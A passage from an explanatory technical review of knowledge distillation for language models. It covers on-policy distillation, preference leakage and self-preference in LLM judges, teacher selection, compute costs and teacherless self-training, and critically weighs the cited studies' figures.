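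OPD could also undo an improvement. When Yang and colleagues started OPD from the SFT student, the share of finished answers fell from 76% to 62%, below the teacher's 78%. This is probably because the teacher had to grade the student's unfinished solutions. When the researchers had the teacher continue such solutions, it rarely reached an answer, even with the correct answer in its prompt. They leave open whether this causes the student's failures or only accompanies them. SFT avoided the problem because its filter kept only correct, and therefore complete, solutions. Unfinished answers accounted for 6.6 of the 7.9 points by which OPD trailed SFT in accuracy.

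### Repairing a student after distillation

A developer who downloads a distilled model often can't repeat the distillation, because the original data isn't public. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) propose a correction that needs only pairs of good and bad answers and some ordinary text. In one pair, about the origin of fortune cookies, the good answer is San Francisco and the bad one is China.

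The method makes a single change to the student's weights θ:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \beta\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The loss L falls as the student favours the good answers more, and β sets the size of the change to the weights. The matrix G, estimated from ordinary text, measures how much each change in the weights would alter the student's other predictions. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks changes with large side effects, and λ keeps the calculation stable.

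The researchers repaired three GPT-2 students and three Qwen students, the largest with 1.2 billion parameters. They scored truthfulness and ethical judgement on a log-odds scale, where lower is better, and used perplexity (how poorly a model predicts text) to check for side effects. Truthfulness scores improved by 1.6% to 6.1% and ethics scores by 5.3% to 8.6%, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%.

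Percentage changes in a logarithmic score are hard to interpret. For the smallest GPT-2 student, the truthfulness score fell from 6.55 to 6.39. If the score is the log of the ratio of the false answer's odds to the true answer's, that ratio fell by about 15%, and the student still gave the false answer much higher odds.

Shubham and colleagues say their method repairs damage from distillation, but they report no scores for the teachers. The student may have been no less truthful than its teacher, or than a small model trained in some other way. The experiments show that a developer can slightly improve a finished student without its original data, but they don't show what, if anything, went wrong during distillation.

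### What teacher tracing can show

Sometimes the auditor doesn't know which model was the teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the teacher from the student's writing. They trained GPT-2 students on text from five possible teachers, covering summaries, question answering and general instructions.

Matching a student's answers to the teacher whose text they most resembled identified the right teacher barely more often than chance. Grammatical patterns worked better. The phrases "a full refund for" and "the broken kettle from" share no words, but both consist of a determiner, an adjective, a noun and a preposition. The researchers listed the teachers' most common four-word patterns of this kind and trained a simple classifier to identify the teacher from them. The classifier was right for 51% to 71% of the students' texts, depending on the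 task, compared with 20% for guessing.

A classifier that used word sequences of up to four words was 44% to 68% accurate. It was 2 to 13 points less accurate than the other classifier on six of the seven tasks and 1 point more accurate on the remaining one. (The paper's running text gives slightly lower figures for three tasks, with the same ranking.) Shared words therefore carry some information about the teacher, though a plain similarity score captures it poorly. Both classifiers can only choose from a list, so they will name the wrong model if the real teacher isn't on it. Two teachers trained on the same data may also leave similar traces.

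An auditor with access to the models' probabilities can trace individual sentences. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely each sentence written by a distilled reasoning model was under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. If the tokens of "Let me check the units" had an average probability of 0.6 under the teacher, 0.2 under the original student and 0.7 under the distilled student, the sentence would count as coming from the teacher. If the probability were 0.3 under both the teacher and the original student, and still 0.7 under the distilled student, it would count as existing behaviour that distillation had strengthened.

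Sentences that came from the teacher tended to appear in correct answers, though this may be because easy questions produce both correct answers and more of the teacher's sentences. In two smaller distilled models, strengthened habits were more common in wrong answers.

A trace of the teacher in a student model shows influence, not harm, because good teachers leave traces too. If the retailer found that its student built sentences like a particular model, it could test the student for that model's known errors, but the resemblance alone would not show that the student had inherited any.

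### How a related judge inflates a score

An auditor can check facts and unfinished answers against a key, but not helpfulness or tone, so many developers ask a strong model to compare the student's answers with those of another model. If that judge also wrote the student's training data, it may favor answers that share its habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave that name to the inflated scores a student gets because its judge is related to the model that generated its training data.

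They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and used SFT to train one student on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, with both teachers of a pair as judges. Let W(A, a) be the share of comparisons that student A wins when its own teacher, a, is the judge, and W(A, b) the share it wins under the other teacher. Their average is M(A). The preference leakage score is

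$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(A,a)-M(A)}{M(A)} + \frac{W(B,b)-M(B)}{M(B)}\right]$$

Here is an example with invented win rates:

| Judge | Student A wins | Student B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher of A | 60% | 40% |
| Teacher of B | 45% | 55% |
| Average | 52.5% | 47.5% |

When its own teacher is the judge, Student A scores 7.5 points above its average of 52.5, a gain of 14.3%. Student B also scores 7.5 points above its average of 47.5, a gain of 15.8%. The leakage score is the average of the two gains, 15%. If both judges had given A 60%, the score would have been zero, so a quality difference that appears under both judges doesn't count as leakage.

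The table shows the average scores on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Teachers, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% would mean each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins. Within the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, the smallest students had the highest scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur often, such as formatting. If so, the retailer's small model would be especially prone to leakage.

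Leakage can occur even when the judge is not the student's teacher. When GPT-4o and Gemini each taught a Mistral model that then taught a second one, the leakage score was still 19% to 22%. It was 8.9% when the judges were other recent models from the teachers' families, and 2.8% when they were older ones. The score rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no threshold below which leakage disappeared. Training with DPO on the teachers' verdicts gave a score of 5.2%.

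The judges usually failed to identify which answers came from their own students. However, a small classifier trained for the task matched 82% of answers to the correct student out of three, so the students' answers did differ in recognisable ways. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when the formatting was removed. Hiding the models' names is therefore unlikely to help much, because features of the writing affect the judge's scores.

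### What the score cannot separate

The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which of them is right. Suppose student A wins 70% of its comparisons under its own teacher and 50% under the other, which gives a score of about 21%. A's teacher may favour its own student, or A may be better in a way the other judge doesn't detect. The definition of preference leakage requires an unrelated judge of equal ability, but the formula doesn't check for either condition.

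A bias that both judges share also cancels out. The near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that both have similar preferences. Both high-scoring pairs include Gemini, so much of the effect could come from one judge with unusual preferences or from students with an unusual style.

The score also grows when one student is much stronger than the other. If the judges disagree by 10 points over two equally good students, the score is 10%. If A wins 90% under its own teacher and 80% under B's, the disagreement is still 10 points, but the score is nearly 20%. This is because B wins 20% under its own teacher, which is 5 points, or a third, above its average of 15%.

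Human verdicts can settle disagreements between two judges. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already judged, each with one answer from a student related to GPT-4. They took the share of the related student's losses that GPT-4 wrongly counted as wins, and subtracted the share of the student's wins that GPT-4 wrongly counted as losses. The difference was 17.8 points, so GPT-4's mistakes favoured the related students. Asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced the difference only to 15.6, while adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

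### Measures of self-preference

Researchers have spent longer studying a simpler version of the problem, which is whether a judge favours its own answers. How often a judge picks its own answers is not a measure of bias alone, because a strong model's answers often deserve to win. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes the win rate a judge gives its own answers and subtracts the rate a panel of three other models gives them. The result, called the DBG score (for the difference between a biased judge and a gold one), was negative for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, which gave its own answers 52.3% of the wins when the panel gave them 54.5%. The panel agreed with people on 74 of 100 test pairs.

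The DBG score can overstate how much a weak judge favors its own answers. Suppose a small model's answers deserve to win 8% of comparisons with a much stronger model's. If the small model judges by guessing, it will pick its own answers about 50% of the time and get a DBG score of about 42 points, even though it has no preference for its own writing. Chen and colleagues report 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 judge with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 for one with 14 billion, and conclude that larger judges are less biased.

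Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate guessing from bias by looking only at questions where the judge's own answer should have lost. They measure how strongly the judge favours that answer over the better one, then replace it with another model's losing answer and measure again. They count only the difference as self-preference. When they repeated four earlier studies this way, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured bias on average, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

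The table gives their figures for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval.

| Judge's parameters | Probability of choosing its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

Larger judges made fewer mistakes in their own favour, but a larger share of those mistakes looks like real self-preference. This reverses the impression given by the DBG scores. However, the method treats all losing answers as equally bad. A 32-billion-parameter model probably loses by a narrow margin more often than the models that supply the replacements, which would make a fair judge appear biased.

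Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, control for answer quality by using only pairs of answers whose scores, averaged over two other models, differ by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They measure how often a judge picks its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtract how often it picks a given answer when neither is its own. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three showed no clear preference. The results ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strong models were not consistently less biased. Asking the most biased judges to compare the answers on five separate qualities reduced their bias by 31.5% on average.

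A judge that likes long answers and writes long answers would still score above zero here, because its own answers are longer than those in the baseline. To remove this effect, a researcher can keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this with four model families in *Who Judges Matters*. No model judged its own answers, so the judge from the same family was always a model of a different size. A Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. For Yi, a weaker family, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%, so both families had an advantage of 7.6 points. A simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased.

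All four families showed an advantage, from 3.4 to 8.4 points. It did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human verdicts, which makes real quality a less likely explanation. However, the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. Much of the advantage was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge. Text from a student that copies its teacher's wording is also likely to be predictable to that teacher, so the same mechanism could contribute to preference leakage.

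Tests on newer models also find that judges favor their own answers or those from their model family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports that judges were slightly less likely to call an answer from their own family unacceptable, though this didn't change the overall ranking of the models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) found that every judge in a medical test ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%. Neither study repeats the preference-leakage experiment, which used teachers and judges from 2024.

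### Choosing a judge for an audit

The retailer should choose a judge unrelated to any model that selected, wrote or reviewed its training data, including the teacher's own teacher if it is known. A different model from the same family may still be too closely related. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge for training and another for testing. Under the independent judge, a student scored 0.771 on a measure of ranking quality and its teacher scored 0.577. According to the paper, the larger teacher had learned quirks of the training judge that the student was too small to copy. An audit by the training judge might have favoured the teacher for those quirks.

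Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that models with a shared lineage may agree because they inherited the same way of deciding. Three judges trained on GPT-4o's answers are therefore closer to one independent opinion than to three. Each judge should also see every pair of answers in both orders, because 55% of verdicts in Awuni and colleagues' experiments changed when the order was reversed.

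Many developers don't disclose what they trained on, so the retailer can't be sure a judge is unrelated. It can have people label some of the same pairs and check whether the judge's mistakes favour the student, as Li and colleagues did. If people preferred the student in 200 pairs and the other model in 200, and the judge got about a fifth of each group wrong, the difference between the two error rates would have a standard error of about 4 points. That would be precise enough to show a bias of 18 points clearly, but not one of 5. The answers should be generated by sampling, since greedy decoding can hide errors. People tend to favour long answers too, so the labellers should mark factual errors separately from their overall preference.

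## What a teacher costs and whether a stronger one helps

Independent judges, control students and human labels add to the cost of using a teacher. Whether they are worth paying for depends on how much the teacher costs and how much it helps.

### The cost of each job

A model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations to read or write one token, and about 6N to train on one. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) warns that this rule is inaccurate for small models that read long texts. It is still accurate enough to compare a teacher's three jobs.

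Suppose the retailer's teacher has 32 billion parameters and its student has 2 billion. A customer's message takes 100 tokens, a reply takes 200, and the instructions for rating a reply take another 200. Each rating is a single number, so generating it takes almost no compute.

To select data, the teacher reads 100,000 exchanges of 500 tokens each, instructions included. That makes 50 million tokens and takes 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training the student once on all 100,000 exchanges would take about a ninth as many operations, so selection by a large model doesn't save compute when the student is this small. The retailer would have to justify selection by the quality of the data. But it only needs to score the exchanges once and can reuse the scores for later students.

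To review answers, the teacher might rate four replies to each of 10,000 messages. Scoring them separately takes four calls of 500 tokens per message. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 12 calls of 700 tokens, which uses 4.2 times as many tokens. Separate scoring was also less easily affected by style, so here it may be less biased as well as cheaper.

For on-policy distillation (OPD), the teacher reads the same 40,000 replies without any rating instructions and returns a probability for each token. This takes less compute than giving each reply a single score. The student also has to write the replies and train on them, which takes about 8 operations per parameter per token, so the teacher uses N_T/(4N_S) times as much compute as the student, or four times as much here. Every new student writes different text, so the retailer has to run the teacher again for each training run.

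| Teacher's job | Tokens the teacher reads | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Score 100,000 exchanges once | 50 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Score four replies to each of 10,000 messages | 20 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Compare those replies in pairs, in both orders | 84 million | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Grade every token of those replies | 12 million | 0.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The ranking depends on reply length. If the student wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning per reply, grading every token would cost about 34 times as much, making it far more expensive than selection.

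At an assumed price of £1 per million tokens, a rented teacher would select the data for £50 or score the replies for £20. But the retailer often can't rent a teacher for OPD. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) points out that proprietary models often don't reveal their probabilities, and that models from different families divide text into tokens differently.

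All these figures assume the teacher already exists. Training a 32-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, or 38,000 times as many as selection. Fine-tuning an existing model on 10 million tokens would take only 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, comparable to the number needed to use it.

### The case for paying

The alternative to a teacher is often a person. At 30 seconds per exchange, reading all 100,000 would take more than 800 hours.

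The retailer could also skip the student and let the large model answer customers. Using the student instead saves about 1.8 × 10¹³ operations on every 300-token exchange, so after about 178,000 exchanges it has saved as much computation as the selection used. At 5,000 exchanges a day, that takes five weeks. This saving justifies using the teacher to select data only if the student would have been too weak otherwise, and random selection, which needs no computation from the teacher, often did about as well with this much data.

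The best-known evidence on the cost of on-policy distillation (OPD) comes from Thinking Machines Lab. Its 8-billion-parameter student scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training on 400,000 teacher-written solutions. The lab then compared two ways to raise that score to 70%.

| Further training | Teacher's operations | Student's operations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on more solutions, extrapolated | 340 × 10¹⁹ | 150 × 10¹⁹ |
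| OPD, about 150 steps | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

How much compute OPD saves depends on whether the teacher's solutions already exist. If they do, SFT uses only the student's 150, which is 9 times as much as OPD. If the developer has to generate them, SFT uses 490, about 30 times as much as OPD. With existing solutions, the lab estimates that SFT takes closer to 18 times as many GPU hours as OPD, because computers can grade many tokens in parallel.

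The lab extrapolated the SFT figures from the trend on smaller datasets, estimating that the student would need about 2 million solutions. If the trend levelled off sooner, OPD would save more. But the figures leave out the first 400,000 solutions, which both methods need. Including them reduces the saving to between 3.4 and 4.4 times.

The lab also counted the operations of a 32-billion-parameter teacher but used one with 8 billion, which worked slightly better. The real run therefore took less compute than the table suggests, and the result is an early hint that a larger teacher isn't always worth the extra compute.

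The lab cites figures from the Qwen team in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score on the same competition from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while OPD raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own comparison, the lab trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched the teacher in under 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. But the lab had to run the reinforcement learning first to get that teacher. A developer who needs only one model would use less compute by keeping the teacher than by also distilling it, so distillation saves compute only from the second student onward.

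### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues studied the same question for pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. In simplified form, the total cost is

$$6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T$$

where N_S and N_T are the sizes of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The terms cover training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. A developer who already has a teacher drops the last term, and one who stores the teacher's predictions for many students can spread the middle one across all of them.

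The researchers judged each student by its loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts real text. With the same resources, distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training only if the student's training budget was below a limit, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had other uses. When the budget included training a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gave the lower loss.

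This makes sense in pre-training, where the text supplies the right answer at every position. With enough text, a student can learn directly from those answers, and a teacher's approximation of them only adds error. A retailer fine-tuning a model on a few good answers is in a different position, and these experiments didn't cover fine-tuning.

The quality of a teacher's predictions affected the student, but the teacher's size had no separate effect. Two teachers with the same loss produced equally good students even if one was much larger. A large teacher takes more compute to run, so when the developer has to train and run the teacher as well as the student, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student and trains on more text.

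Beyond a certain point, better teachers produced worse students, a pattern known as the capacity gap. This happened because better teachers were harder for the student to imitate, and eventually that difficulty outweighed the benefit of a better teacher. Busbridge and colleagues also warn that a student may inherit its teacher's bias even when the training text is unbiased, but they didn't measure this.

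### When the strongest teacher does worse

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in OPD. The student was a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. The two strongest teachers were Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, both trained further with reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests. The last two columns show variants of OPD that limit the effect of extreme grades by capping them or compressing them with a logarithm.

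| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, ordinary OPD | Student, capped grades | Student, compressed grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.2% | 28.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 26.7% | 28.1% | 26.8% |

The stronger teacher was 15 points better than the weaker one, but it produced a slightly worse student every time. The paper describes this as a failure, with accuracy on one test stuck near 2%, but its results table gives 9.4% for that test, or 13.5% with capped grades. The student still learned a great deal from both teachers, since it averaged only 4.5% on the seven tests before training.

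To explain the result, Wang and colleagues measure whether a teacher gives higher grades to correct answers than to wrong ones. They call this informativeness:

$$I = \mathbb{E}[\,\bar g \mid \text{correct}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\bar g \mid \text{wrong}\,]$$

Here ḡ is the average of log p − log q over an answer's tokens, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. If ḡ averages −0.20 for correct answers and −0.35 for wrong ones, informativeness is the difference, +0.15, and training favours the correct answers. For the 4-billion-parameter teacher, informativeness stayed negative, so the grades favoured wrong answers.

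The better teacher's informativeness also started out negative and rose above zero only during training, so a developer who measured it beforehand would have rejected the teacher that eventually produced the best student. A short trial could be misleading too, because with two weaker teachers the student improved quickly on an easier test and then levelled off.

The ranking reversed when the student was the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B, which had already had instruction training. On the four hardest tests it averaged 34.4% with the 4-billion-parameter teacher and 33.4% with the smaller one. The stronger teacher's advantage was only one point, though Wang and colleagues call it decisive and that teacher itself scored about 20 points higher on the same tests.

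### Compatibility and new knowledge

Informativeness doesn't explain every failure. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation*, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with two different teachers. Training with a copy of the student that had undergone reinforcement learning closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. Training with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, which had slightly higher scores, brought no improvement.

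Yet both teachers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones about equally well. For a randomly chosen pair of student answers, one correct and one incorrect, the failing teacher gives the correct answer the higher average grade 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that the failing teacher's grades pushed the student in directions that largely cancelled out, but they haven't tested this.

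The two runs differed more clearly in how much the student's and teacher's most likely tokens overlapped. The overlap rose from 72% to over 91% in the successful run but hardly changed in the failing one. Training only on the shared tokens worked about as well as training on all of the student's most likely tokens.

The student improved substantially when the researchers used, as the teacher, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that had been through further reinforcement learning, so size wasn't the obstacle. They conclude that a teacher needs to have learned something the student's own training didn't cover. A larger model trained on the same material may score higher but still not help the student much.

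Extra training before on-policy distillation (OPD) can sometimes repair a poor match between teacher and student. Li and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter teacher write 200,000 solutions and trained a base student on them before starting OPD. The student finished well ahead of one that went straight to OPD, but generating the solutions adds to the developer's costs.

### A stronger teacher may mainly supply more data

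Kajitsuka and colleagues, who used SFT on step-by-step solutions, reach a more favourable conclusion about strong teachers. They argue that earlier studies of the capacity gap omitted a basic comparison with the student's score before distillation. When they added it to one such study, most students were worse at mathematics after training than before, so the study had been comparing how much training harmed them.

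They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers beat students by more than 30 points on average, and compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters. Distillation consistently helped on 11 of the tasks. Eight of these showed signs of a capacity gap, where the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher. But when the larger teacher was far more accurate, students of every size did at least as well with it as with the smaller one.

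That finding is based mainly on two tasks, completing sequences of brackets and sorting words. Most results come from a single run and about 100 test questions per task. A developer choosing between a weak teacher and a much stronger one could reasonably use the finding, but the evidence that it holds generally is weak.

The stronger teacher helped mainly by supplying more correct solutions. The researchers train only on solutions with the right final answer, and on these two tasks the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many as the weaker one. When they kept only problems that both teachers had solved, most of the stronger teacher's advantage disappeared, so its explanations were apparently no easier to learn from.

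*CLI-Universe* (2026) offers some support from a different task, operating a computer through typed commands. Changing the teacher from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to Kimi-K2.6 raised a 32-billion-parameter student's score from 31.2% to 33.4%. Discarding failed attempts, which cut the training set from 10,000 examples to 6,000, raised the score from 28.2% to 33.4%. A developer who can check answers may therefore gain more from filtering than from a better teacher.

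These results are consistent with those from OPD. In SFT with a filter, a stronger teacher contributes correct answers that the student can copy. In OPD, the teacher grades the student's own attempts, and being good at mathematics doesn't guarantee useful grades.

### Grading stored answers

A teacher's grades also become less useful as the student's answer gets longer. Li and colleagues cut off a student's long answers at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. In their on-policy distillation experiments, answer limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens worked best, so paying for longer answers may produce a worse student.

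*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this problem with Semi-OPD, which stores the untrained student's answers and the teacher's probabilities for them. The grades still change during training because the student's own probabilities change.

Semi-OPD beat ordinary OPD on 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs, by up to 13.1 points at the end of training, and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the other three. The paper's largest speed-up, 11.4 times, comes from comparing answers of up to 4,000 tokens with answers of up to 16,000. The speed-up was smaller when the limits were equal.

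| Student and teacher | Length limit | OPD, GPU hours | Semi-OPD, GPU hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | 4,000 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3, 4B and 30B | 4,000 | 77.3 | 31.0 | 2.5 times |
| Qwen3, 14B and 235B | 16,000 | 480.0 | 63.0 | 7.6 times |
| Nemotron, 30B and 30B | 16,000 | 301.4 | 66.4 | 4.5 times |

These runs were too short to use any prompt twice, so the teacher graded the same number of answers under both methods, and the savings must come from elsewhere. The student's answers usually grew longer during training under OPD, while Semi-OPD used stored answers of fixed length. Semi-OPD also lets all the processors work on one job at a time, so none of them has to wait for new text.

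The advantage was largest when teacher and student shared few of their 64 most likely tokens. In such pairs, OPD led the student to write long, hesitant answers that the teacher would never have written and couldn't grade well. The earlier, shorter answers were closer to the teacher's own, but replacing them with answers written by the teacher made the student do worse. The student learned most when the teacher graded the student's own answers, as long as they weren't too unlike the teacher's.

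Semi-OPD performed worse than OPD when the student was a base model whose first answers were poor. The student's starting ability may also explain why studies disagree about preparatory SFT. It helped Li and colleagues' base student, but it lowered the final accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' students, which could already follow instructions.

Neither group measured inherited errors. Semi-OPD might delay the student from learning a rare teacher error even longer than OPD does, because training can't directly reward a token missing from the stored answers, though shared weights could still pass the error on. Fixed data also led to teacher hacking in earlier experiments, but the teacher had written the text in those.

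### Improvement without a teacher

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, question whether the teacher is needed at all. They counted a teacher's grade for the final answer to a mathematics problem as noise if it was negative for a correct answer or positive for a wrong one. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the share of noisy grades rose from 30.6% with a 4-billion-parameter teacher to 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter teacher. The largest teacher gave nearly every final answer a negative grade, whether it was right or wrong.

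These grades don't measure whether a final answer is right, as the ice-cube problem showed. More surprisingly, training only on answers with noisy grades improved the student about as much as training only on the rest.

Ding and Zhang then replaced the teacher with a fixed rule that graded −0.5 each of the 20% of tokens the student had given the lowest probabilities. This worked as well as ordinary OPD. A fixed grade of +0.2 reduced the student's answers to nonsense. Their full method, On-Policy Self-Adaptation (OPSA), gives a stronger penalty where the student is less certain about the next token.

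| Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| After OPD with a 4-billion-parameter teacher | 22.2% |
| After OPSA | 35.8% |
| Before training, with thinking mode switched on | 35.2% |

The last row helps explain the result. Qwen3-1.7B has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, and the researchers trained it with this mode off. After OPSA, it scored about as well as it already could with the mode on, and its answers grew longer and contained more words such as "wait". Much of the gain therefore seems to come from recovering a skill the model already had. The OPSA student reached 40.7% with thinking mode on, so some of the improvement was new. Olmo models gained less, at 5 to 9 points per test.

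OPSA also does not show that a teacher adds nothing. Semi-OPD used the same student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and scored 50.3% and 38.9% on two of these tests, compared with 48.9% and 35.3% for OPSA. The two papers used different settings, so the small difference means little, but ordinary OPD was evidently a weak baseline.

Self-training also can't supply information the student lacks, such as the retailer's return policy. A teacher that improves accuracy only slightly can still pass on its faults, as in the planted-error experiments. A developer could therefore pay for a teacher, get an improvement that a fixed rule would also have produced, and end up with a student that repeats the teacher's errors.

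### Whose bias remains after self-training

Self-training adds no new bias from a teacher, but it may strengthen the student's own, because a penalty on unlikely tokens applies whether or not they are right. Suppose the retailer's student gives the return window as 30 days in 90% of replies and as 14 days, the correct answer, in the other 10%, and that "14" is penalized but "30" is not. Each time the student writes "14", a grade of −0.5 lowers the log-odds of that answer by 2η × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9η, where η is the learning rate, so the correct answer becomes rarer. If the student were right 90% of the time, the penalty would instead fall on the wrong answer and make it rarer.

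Self-training of this kind would therefore reduce occasional mistakes and reinforce consistent ones, as do methods that reward a student for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Ding and Zhang trained the student this way on AIME 2024, and it became more consistent, but consistently wrong on some problems. Its average accuracy rose from 13.4% to 19.9%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 40% to 30%.

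OPSA didn't have this effect, and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts doubled to 80%. Ding and Zhang attribute this to the way OPSA spreads probability among the likely tokens where the student is uncertain. But the student may not be uncertain at the points where it apologises or favours a brand, and Ding and Zhang measured accuracy and variety of wording, not such habits.

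The student's own bias may also have come from a teacher. Qwen3-1.7B learned from larger Qwen3 models before Ding and Zhang began their work, so training it without a teacher keeps whatever bias it inherited and might strengthen it. To find out, researchers could plant a preference in a student by distillation, then train one copy with OPSA and another with OPD from an unbiased teacher. If the preference grew under OPSA and faded under OPD, a teacher would be worth using to remove bias.
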